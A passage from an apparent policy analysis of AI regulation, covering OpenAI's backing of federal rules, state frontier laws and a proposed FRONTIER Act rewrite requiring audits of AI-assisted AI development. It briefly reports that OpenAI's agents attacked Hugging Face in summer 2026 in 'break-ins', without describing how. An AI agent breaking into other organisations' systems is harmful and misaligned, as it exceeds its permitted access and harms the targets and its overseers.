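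This is a real change from the vague promises of 2023, at least on audits. OpenAI already preferred federal to state rules when it opposed SB 1047, so its call is less of a reversal than it appears. A company may support a national law because it would raise standards everywhere or because it would replace a strict state law with a lenient federal one. Whether a company backs Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act will help show its motive, because a company that mainly wanted to escape strict state laws would have little reason to support the bill.

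### Elections, incidents and faster progress

California and New York passed their frontier laws in 2025, and Illinois signed its law in early July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The summer's break-ins therefore can't have caused any of these laws. The pledges may well have shaped their content, since the states had safety frameworks available to copy and Congress had left a gap.

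The break-ins better explain later developments, including OpenAI's call for regulation, the September accord at the White House and Britain's proposed powers over AI companies. All of these could have happened without the 2023 pledges as a precedent, although the accord clearly resembles those pledges.

The midterm elections then changed what Congress might pass. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan published her plan for the rewrite 16 days after her party won the House, and her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to it. Her new version would also require audits and disclosure where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 don't specifically cover this use of AI, and people are demanding rules for it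 because the technology has moved so fast.
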